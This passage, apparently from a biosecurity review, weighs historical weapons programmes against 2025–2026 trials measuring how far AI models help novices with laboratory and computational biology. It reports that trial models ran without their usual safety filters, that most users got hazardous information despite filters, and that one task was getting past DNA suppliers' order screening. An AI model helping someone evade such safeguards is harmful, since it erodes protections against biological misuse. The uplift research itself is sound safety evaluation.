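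Two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, began work half-time. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory had planned for the project to take one year, but it took two and a half years and about three person-years of work. The physicists received security clearances because any weapon design they produced would be secret by law, but they had to avoid all classified information. They could ask for unclassified calculations and technical help. They put every technical question in writing so that no expert could give them a hint through a facial expression.

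The physicists could choose between two types of weapon and took the harder one, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers commented that a real government might care more about quick results. The physicists had a complete early design by December 1965 and submitted a final one a year later. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test", in which the laboratory assessed the design without building it. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department notice from the time called the design workable. The government still keeps the technical grounds for that verdict secret.

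This is strong evidence against one part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's case, their interviewees' claim that a designer needs years beside experienced colleagues. The three physicists had no such colleagues and no tests, yet experts judged their design sound. The two findings are consistent if a first, simple weapon leaves much more room for error than the advanced ones the interviewees had worked on.

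The experiment also had advantages that a real country might lack. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and these three, who were novices only in weapons design, ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. In the report that Frank edited, they note that, unlike the scientists at wartime Los Alamos, they knew a bomb was possible and could read two decades of new publications in related fields. A committee of senior Livermore staff stood in for the groups that would have done experiments and some of the calculations in a real programme. Its members didn't give away secrets, but as experts at a weapons laboratory they probably gave better answers than a new country's own staff could have.

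In other ways the rules made the work harder. The physicists could not explain and defend their ideas to a wider group of colleagues, which Frank called a vital kind of feedback. They spent a lot of time wording their questions and interpreting the answers. Early on they put off some requests and dropped others because they were "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary". Anyone who has to ask for help in writing may have the same difficulty, whether a person or a machine answers.

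Above all, nobody in the experiment built anything. The design reportedly had enough detail for a machine shop to make the device, but the British and Soviet teams also had good descriptions, and they had the most trouble making the parts. A separate estimate in the report was that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, employ several hundred people and cost around $10 million a year to run. The experiment included none of the organisation, manufacture or repeated failure that such a plant would involve. It measured how far skilled people could get with finding and understanding published work, and most of the recorded difficulties of real programmes came after that stage.

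Frank did not conclude that documents are enough. In a briefing on the results, he mentioned the popular belief that the secret of the bomb could be passed on in a few pieces of paper, and said that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

### Biological programmes and the problem of organisation

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the hard part of making biological weapons is using the materials and equipment rather than getting them. She disputes the view that these weapons are cheap and easy to make, which many analysts have inferred because the materials are less scarce than those for nuclear weapons. She interviewed former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan for the book, and supports her argument with the records of five programmes.

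| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons; its most ambitious research never got past exploration |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective weapons |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
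| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its biological programme had money but never produced a working weapon.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces these results to the way people worked together. In a large project, specialists from different fields develop collective knowledge that no one member has in full. It grows when people talk freely, learn from one another and stay in their jobs, and it fades when the team breaks up. Management, funding and political support also affect it. Secrecy, which terrorist groups need even more than states do, is particularly damaging because a programme that hides from outsiders usually also restricts what its own members may tell each other.

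This explanation accounts for why large, rich programmes with many trained scientists did so badly, which a simple lack of skill does not. It also makes the role of tacit knowledge hard to isolate, because a programme with poor management, frequent interruptions and frightened staff might fail even if every technique were written down. The results in the table also depend on a high standard of success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks whether programmes obtained effective weapons in proportion to what they spent, whereas a government worried about terrorism has to ask whether a small group could do serious harm at all.

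Kathleen Vogel, who has also studied the American and Soviet programmes, calls this shared know-how "communally synthesized" tacit knowledge. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, use her work and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's to challenge a common claim about synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things easier to engineer. The claim is that standard parts and cheaper services remove the need for skill and so put weapons within reach of amateurs. Two political scientists wrote in 2009 that the field was mounting a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues call the claim a myth, along with four others about amateur biologists, cheap DNA, newly designed diseases and what terrorists want. By "myth" they mean a misleading assumption that shapes policy, and they do not claim that there is no threat.

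They reply that professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of the supposedly easy process. Standard parts do not remove the need for skill. Engineers build aircraft from well-understood components, but a member of the public cannot build one and fly it. Some tasks become simpler, while others become more complicated and require new skills.

Jefferson and colleagues based their analysis on years of attending scientific and policy meetings, a review of documents and a workshop with 23 specialists. That method is better suited to studying what people in the field believe than to showing how much an untrained person could do. They used the documents mostly to confirm and illustrate ideas they had already formed at the meetings. Their description of laboratory practice is also twelve years old.

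Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but they insist that analysts who ignore tacit knowledge misjudge the threat. They follow Collins's categories and call relational tacit knowledge "weak." This kind is the most likely to erode, because a film or an online discussion can preserve details that a journal article leaves out. Groups whose members do not trust each other benefit least from such technology.

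### Whether harm requires an expert

In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, challenged the reassurance that many people draw from this literature. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn routine manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. The scientists accept that this judgement is a real barrier for novices.

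They therefore agree with MacKenzie, Spinardi and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that expert skill exists and is hard to acquire, but deny that a person needs it to cause serious harm. They think the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that a determined beginner can overcome the inexperience that others rely on as a safeguard.

If that is right, the histories of state programmes are much less relevant, because those programmes were meant to produce dependable military weapons. To show how many people have basic skills, Jia and colleagues point out that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students take part each year in iGEM, an international competition in synthetic biology. These figures cannot show whether basic skills are enough. Graduates have had years of teaching, and iGEM students work in teams with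 instructors. Jefferson and colleagues cite the same competition as evidence that beginners still need guidance. Both readings are reasonable, since the students show that young people can learn the work but usually learn it from someone.

A person who has mastered each technique may also get stuck partway through a long task, if an unexpected failure calls for judgement that beginners lack. This can be tested, and researchers have had 153 novices attempt harmless versions of such work in a laboratory. The claim about the simplest route is harder to check in public, because a full demonstration would be dangerous. For now it rests on the roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience of the people making it. Such experience is a good basis for judging how hard a technique is, but a weaker one for judging whether an isolated group would finish the whole task.

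### Histories without a control group

These histories cover only the handful of programmes that historians know about. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's after a war, and former Soviet scientists began to talk after their state collapsed. The record would omit a secret programme that succeeded and stayed hidden, which would make the task look harder than it is. It would also omit a small group that gave up after a few weeks and told nobody, which would make the task look easier. Nobody knows which omission is larger. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that reliable information was scarce for every nuclear programme after China's, because governments ran them covertly.

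The people who provide the evidence often have an interest in what it shows. Weapons designers wanted to keep testing, and former weapons scientists may prefer to describe their work as difficult. Biosecurity researchers who warn of a threat and scholars who have long doubted it both have positions to defend. These interests are no reason to dismiss their evidence, but agreement is especially valuable when it comes from people who had an interest in disagreeing, such as the computing specialists who said their programs were not enough.

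No programme had a comparison group. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description and China had almost nothing, but the two countries also differed in wealth, industry, political priority and the year they began. The Nth Country Experiment was closer to a controlled study because its organisers decided what information the participants could use. However, they did not set up another team with access to classified documents or experienced designers, so the result shows that three excellent physicists could succeed without such help, but not how much time it would have saved them.

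## A laboratory trial with 153 novices in molecular biology

From June to August 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that, unlike the weapons programmes, had a comparison group. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory, about half of them with AI, and counted how many got each of five techniques to work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised controlled trial of AI help for novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory.

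By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that helped run the trial. But a written test cannot show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage to do the physical lab work.

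The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. Participants then had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into a specified whole (molecular cloning), produce a virus, and measure an amount of RNA. The researchers called cell culture, cloning and virus production the core sequence because they represent the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They chose a harmless virus and did not use the product of one task in the next.

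### Who took part and what they could use

Active Site advertised for participants at universities around Boston, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and paid them by the hour. Four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and other fields. So most were new to lab work but used to studying, and many knew some biology.

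An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course on using AI, so the course could not give one group an advantage. The groups worked in separate spaces for 39 four-hour sessions.

Both groups could use search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging. Participants could not phone an expert, which several of the British laser builders had done when they got stuck. Firewalls blocked the control group's access to AI, including the AI summaries in search results.

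The AI group could also use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally stop answers on dangerous biology. They got access to new models as the companies released them, including GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Both groups had to do all their research during the sessions. In a survey at the end, four people in the control group admitted to using AI at least once, but leaving them out of the analysis changed none of the conclusions.

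### Goals without protocols

For each task, participants received a goal and the standard their result had to meet, but no protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions). They had to find a suitable method, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. Staff trained them only in safety.

Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a beginner learning alone, so they did not give participants a printed protocol. With one, participants would not have had to find, choose and understand a published technique, and the trial would have measured little besides manual skill. The researchers did supply a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, so the trial could not measure whether AI helps with buying supplies, setting up a laboratory or keeping a group together.

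Participants could try each task as often as they liked within the eight weeks, so one bad day did not count as failure.

The graders did not know which participants had used AI. Participants worked under pseudonyms and labelled their samples with secret codes. Two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began and finished their analysis plan and code before learning who was in which group. Kathleen Vogel, who has studied shared know-how in weapons programmes, sat on the advisory board. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

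The researchers changed some pass marks. On the second day, they added an easier standard for moving on from the warm-up because so few people were passing. After the sessions ended, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, since participants had received too little material to reach it. They made this change before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

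### More successes on most tasks, but not on the full sequence

Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five in the control group. Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rate for each task, and these rates correspond to the counts below.

| Task | AI group (77 people) | Control group (76 people) | Risk ratio |
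|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

The 95% confidence interval for the core sequence result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

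Cell culture gave the clearest sign of a benefit, with success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about six times in a hundred, just above the usual limit of five. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). Excluding the other participants after random assignment could bias this comparison, although the two groups lost almost equal numbers. A bigger concern is that the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance.

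The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Participants in that group who succeeded needed a median of three attempts, compared with four in the control group. In the warm-up, the medians were five and eight, respectively.

The virus production result is weaker than its risk ratio suggests. The researchers had also set an intermediate milestone for each task, and ten people in each group reached the one for virus production. The AI group did better only on the final measure, whose pass mark had changed.

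These results surprised most of the people who had tried to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to forecast the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 30% for the control group and 40% for the AI group. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

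### How steady progress can end in a null result

Completing the core sequence required success at all three tasks. Only 12 people with AI and 14 without finished the cloning, so at most that many could complete the sequence. The AI group's lead in cell culture could raise its total only if the same people also finished the cloning, the one task on which AI users did slightly worse.

Active Site explains the pattern by multiplying the chances at each stage, as in the telescope example. Doing this with the success rates in the table would give one or two people with AI and one without. The real totals of four and five are higher, probably because able people tended to succeed at several tasks. With totals this small, one or two people could change which group comes out ahead.

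To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, starting with whether a person had begun the task at all. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. The exception was the last step of cloning. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and puts the AI group ahead at 16 of 17.)

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Everyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts with more people can stay ahead for several steps without further help from AI. The statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to each task is a better guide. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

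Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a model that assumes AI has a related, though not identical, effect on each. For a "typical" task of this kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. For the core sequence, the raw ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because it draws on the better results from other tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Its estimate for the sequence depends on the assumption that cloning resembles the other tasks, which the transcripts of participants' conversations with AI give reason to doubt.

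AI most likely helped more beginners get started and make somewhat more progress, without getting more of them past the hardest task within eight weeks. It is unlikely to have increased completion of the full sequence as much as the forecasters expected, but so few participants succeeded that a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

### YouTube and the limits of written advice

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that handling cells without contaminating them, or judging by eye whether they are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. This fits the history of the laser, whose builders copied a feature they had seen but could not explain.

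The rating doesn't show that YouTube helped more than AI did. The AI group divided its time among models from three companies, so credit for AI's help was split among them. YouTube was available to both groups, so it cannot account for a difference between them. A video can help someone only after they know which technique to look up, and a chatbot can tell them that.

Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

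People varied greatly in how much they used the models. The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a dish of cells might have given the model more information than a beginner's description. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions. METR takes the low use of photographs as a sign that the trial may have understated how much the models could help a more practised user.

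### Wrong choices before the bench work

Nine months after the results were published, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, concentrates on cloning, the task that had held the AI group back. Participants had to work out which of a set of DNA pieces would fit together and by which method. They could do this entirely on a computer, before any bench work began.

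In the original data, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for cloning, and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. This made it look as if the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. They redid the count based on what each person had used in their last attempt.

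| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilfully they carried it out. The other 17 had a workable plan. Under the original coding, those figures would have been 4 and 44, so the recount shifts most of the known failures from lab work to planning at the computer.

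The handwork looks less difficult when the success rate is calculated only among people with a workable plan. Twelve successes among the 56 people first coded as correct is 21%, but 12 among the 29 with a workable plan is 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the upper limit for success at the bench, since nobody can know how the others would have done with the right plan. More than half of those who tried failed to make a workable plan, and the 29 who made one may also have been more careful or able in the laboratory. If the 31 people with a bad plan would all have failed at the bench even with the right one, the rate for all 60 would be 20%. If they had matched the 29's success rate, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded instead of 12.

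Counting only the last attempt adds some uncertainty. A person who started with the right pieces, made mistakes in the lab work and then switched to the wrong pieces would appear in the table as having chosen the wrong ones. The totals don't show how often this happened, though the notebooks might.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Some people took the trial as confirmation that the need for hands-on skill protects against misuse, while others replied that the models of 2025 were not good enough. The recount supports the second view for much of the cloning task. In the transcripts, models recommended the wrong pieces and the wrong method, and a beginner had little chance of noticing. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and lists of materials. They also found that the AI group first requested materials sooner than the control group,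 but requested the correct ones at a similar rate.

Participants could also make a wrong choice without receiving wrong advice. Some wrote vague questions or left out information the model needed, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse on poor questions than newer ones do. Others may have misunderstood a sound answer. All these failures happened before the bench work, but a model that always answered good questions correctly would eliminate only those caused by wrong advice.

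Counts from the AI group alone also cannot explain why it did no better than the control group, which faced the same puzzle without AI and had 14 successes. To show that bad advice cancelled out a benefit, researchers would need to compare how many people in each group had a workable plan and how many of those people carried it out successfully.

Hand skill still matters after the recount. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. In virus production, participants received the DNA ready-made and had no such puzzle to solve, yet only 14 of the 53 AI users who had succeeded at cell culture also succeeded at virus production. Some of the others probably ran out of time, because they could not start until their cells were growing well. But cell culture is also supposed to depend on know-how that people learn from a mentor, and more than half the control group managed it with the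 internet alone.

SecureBio had an interest in the outcome, since its scientists had argued a month earlier that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people think. The recount is still credible, because anyone with access to the notebooks can check the entries it relies on, and its team was not hostile to the trial. Mak had commented on a draft of the original paper, and Jon Sanders, a fourth member of the team, had helped with the trial.

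If bad advice caused most of the failures, repeating the trial with a better chatbot should produce more successes, even with equally clumsy participants. The results should change little if the main cause was poor manual skill.

Either result would be about how well novices carry out existing techniques. Every task had a known solution that participants could in principle find online, including cloning, where the models failed by giving wrong answers. The trial therefore could not have detected much benefit from new knowledge, even if the models could provide it.

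### The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had suggested a larger benefit. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model older than most of those in the Boston trial, and five had the internet alone. Over three days they had to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

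On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. All five with AI and four of the five without passed the first day. The groups differed more on the second day, when three of the five with AI passed and one of the remaining four without. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have an overall lead at least this large about one time in four by chance.

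People who failed could try again, and one more succeeded in each group. That should bring the totals to four with AI and two without, but the study's text reports three without. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the pilot, reproduces a caption that puts the AI group one person ahead after both attempts, which is consistent with three in the group without AI. The study doesn't resolve the discrepancy, so only the first-attempt figures are safe to use.

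Even those figures reflect some help from staff, who stepped in when participants got stuck, for instance by helping them write another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. Participants in Boston had no such help. The pilot therefore measured what AI adds when an expert is available, and the expert may have helped some people in the control group succeed who would otherwise have failed.

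The pilot is more useful for its staff's observations. In early runs, the version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Volunteers found this version distracting and went back to reading text. The commentary points out that such a confident mistake can waste hours of lab work and tempt people to improvise unsafely. The text-only model used in the final version seemed to fix the problem, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

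### What newer models might change

Neither laboratory study used a 2026 model, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and they expect a new trial to find more uplift. This is good evidence that models' mistakes are now a smaller obstacle, but it comes from testing models, and a beginner with the right plan still has to carry it out.

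After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected much less change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. They did not have the recount, which gives a specific reason to expect a bigger improvement in cloning.

New models come out faster than trials can test them. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. METR proposes a new trial about every six months. It considers skilled staff harder to find than money, and notes that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there.

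Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points in real drug and genomics research and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory actually did. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge but had failed to use it. A beginner following an established method needs less of this judgement than a drug researcher, unless something goes wrong that no manual describes.

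## Novices solving biology problems on a computer

Participants in the Boston trial had to plan their work and then do it by hand. Eight days after the trial's results appeared in February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI developers, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of novices who worked only at a computer. They reported that AI made a much larger difference to these novices than to the Boston participants.

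### Fifty-seven people and eight task sets

The researchers defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of the 57 novices, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered short questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did one long coding task each.

The short questions came from six tests, on topics such as virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens and common molecular biology techniques. Participants had 90 minutes for most questions and four to six hours for the longest. The other two task sets required code. One had three tasks, each with a five-hour limit. The other, "long-form virology", was a six-part design problem that could take 13 hours.

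Each of the ten people who answered short questions alternated between working with AI and without it. This removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but what a person learned from a model on one question could help them answer a later one without AI, which would shrink the measured effect. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to one condition.

Without AI, participants could search the web, using a view of Google's results that leaves out AI summaries. With AI, they could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare the answers. Some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts.

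The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 evaluation in which 20 novices had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten with a model called Beam and ten with another called Kimi K3. Seventeen scored zero, and the report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But the evaluation had no internet-only group, so nobody can calculate the uplift from either model. The low scores suggest that it was small, since a model cannot have caused more successes than there were, though ten people per model is too few to set a firm limit.

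### Short-answer questions

Novices scored an average of 0.051 out of 1 on virology troubleshooting without AI and 0.277 with it. On practical work with pathogens, the averages were 0.104 and 0.413.

To get a question right, a participant had to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. The lists had four to ten statements, so someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get between one question in 16 and one in 1,024 right. A score of 0.051 after up to 90 minutes of searching is therefore not far above guesswork. Participants submitted their best guess every half hour, and scores without AI hardly changed over that time, while scores with AI rose on most of the tests.

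Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, including virology troubleshooting, where the experts averaged 0.222, and pathogens, where they averaged 0.310. The experts scored higher on molecular biology techniques, at 0.325 against 0.253. But the comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, at most a third of the novices' time. The extra time cannot explain the whole result, because novices without AI had it too.

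### What the figure of 4.16 means

Over all the tasks, the study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. It also reports that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. These figures don't fit together if 4.16 is a ratio of accuracies, because 4.16 times 5% is nearly 21%. They do fit if it is an odds ratio, which is how the results section labels the interval:

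1. An accuracy of 5% means 5 right answers for every 95 wrong ones, so the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053.
2. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives 0.219.
3. Odds of 0.219 correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18.0%.

The small remaining gap comes from rounding. For example, if accuracy without AI was 4.8%, the same steps give 17.3%. Accuracy itself therefore rose to about three and a half times its level without AI. If that level was exactly 5%, the interval becomes roughly 2.4 to 5.3 times.

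Other publications have repeated the larger figure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives it as "4.16 times more accurate", and *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the Boston trial, rounds it to four times. The mistake is small here only because so few answers were right. If half the answers without AI had been right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant that accuracy rose to 81%, or 1.6 times the original.

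### Longer coding tasks

The largest gain came on a task in which participants designed pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence. The average score was 0.167 without AI and 0.778 with it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the three five-hour tasks, reports that biologists with doctorates or similar experience averaged 0.33 on this task without AI.

Only about 15 novices attempted the task. If each either passed or failed, the averages are consistent with seven successes among nine people with AI and one among six without. One more success in the control group would then have doubled its score. The direction of the result is credible, but its size is uncertain.

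Novices with AI also did better at programming a laboratory robot. Nobody in either group scored on the remaining five-hour task, which involved getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

Long-form virology was the only task set on which AI did not help. The control group averaged 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 15 people. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and the control group on three.

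Everyone who attempted this problem first received a published paper describing the underlying method and had two hours to study it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching for the right source. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, gives the same explanation in its summary.

The explanation is plausible, but it fits poorly with the execution account, which holds that AI helps people carry out published techniques. Novices who had the paper didn't need to find a description, but they still had to understand it and turn it into a design, and AI should have helped with those steps. It may have helped too little for the study to detect. Or something other than the paper may explain the result, since this problem was also longer than the others and had its own marking scheme. Researchers could test the explanation by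 randomly assigning both the paper and the AI, which would make four groups. If the explanation is right, AI should help novices without the paper much more than those with it.

### When the model does better alone

Zhang and colleagues also gave many of the tasks to AI models alone, and the models often scored higher than novices using AI.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
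| Molecular biology techniques | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Practical work with pathogens | 0.413 | 0.411 on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 on average, 0.211 for the best |

The novices' lead on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that they added something. The test had only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped it early because a few participants had found the questions online.

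The novices scored lower partly because they rejected good answers. More than four fifths of AI users tried to verify what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Checking is normally sensible, but a novice who can't judge the answer may replace a right one with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

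Rejection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose a model is right 49% of the time, a novice's own answers are right 5% of the time, and the novice rejects right and wrong answers equally often. To score 25%, the novice would have to reject more than half of the model's answers. Some of the loss probably came from unclear questions or using a weaker model. Participants also didn't know in advance which model would do best on a test.

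Other fields show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an earlier analysis by the same team, in which people with AI did better than either alone where the person was stronger, but worse than AI alone where the AI was stronger. On specialist questions, the AI will usually be stronger than a novice. The same paper also cites a medical trial in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

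A novice who adds nothing to the model's work still gets real uplift, because copying a correct answer gives a better result than they would have reached with a search engine. But the study then measures the model, and the novice's skill hardly matters. If the novice makes the result worse, the measured uplift understates how much the same tool could help someone who used it better. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it after several years of practice. The novices' scores measure current use, and the models' scores are a rough guide to what practised users could reach.

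These scores are only a rough guide because the researchers gave the models finished questions, many with a list of possible answers. In a real project, someone has to notice that something is wrong and decide what to ask. The scores may therefore overstate what a model could do for a person who doesn't know where the problem lies.

### A method learned or an answer passed on

Many participants used AI simply to get answers. According to an AI model's coding of their notes, 80.5% of AI users had asked for a direct answer at least once, for instance by pasting in the question, and 76.6% had asked for an explanation. Written responses averaged 92 words with AI and 41 without, and Zhang and colleagues think the longer ones often contained text from the models.

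Participants' notes differed on how much they had learned. One person working on pathogen questions felt that they were finding answers more than learning the principles, while another, working on long-form virology, wrote that they had come to understand the method. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as people who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without.

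This study did not retest people on similar problems without AI, which researchers would have to do to tell learning from copying. The difference may not matter for a single question, but it could in a long project, because a person who has only copied an answer may not know what to do when something fails.

Zhang and colleagues also draw on these notes to report that 89.6% of AI users had little difficulty getting hazardous information despite the models' safety filters. But that figure includes everyone whose notes mentioned no such difficulty, including anyone who never asked a question that a model would refuse.

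### Known answers and a task without a published method

Like the Boston trial, this study used tasks with known solutions, so it could detect little of any benefit that came from new knowledge. Its main result was that novices who made almost no progress with the internet did much better when a model found, explained or applied what specialists already knew, which fits the execution account.

However, the known answer to a troubleshooting question may come from a virologist's experience and never have been published. Readers cannot tell from the scores whether a model found its answer in a text or worked it out.

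The five-hour coding tasks come closer to separating the two accounts. Liu and colleagues tested eight newer and older models on these tasks without novices. Some models got perfect scores on designing DNA pieces and on programming the robot, which both rely on widely published methods. The models did worst on getting past suppliers' checks, for which Liu and colleagues knew of no published method. The novices' results follow the same pattern, with gains on the first two tasks and none on the third.

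The execution account predicts this pattern, but one task without a published method is weak evidence. The task may have been harder than the others, and several models refused to attempt it. The models that did answer still beat the median expert, so they may be able to do some work that nobody has described in print, even though the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study got no benefit from that ability.

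### From a design to a result at the bench

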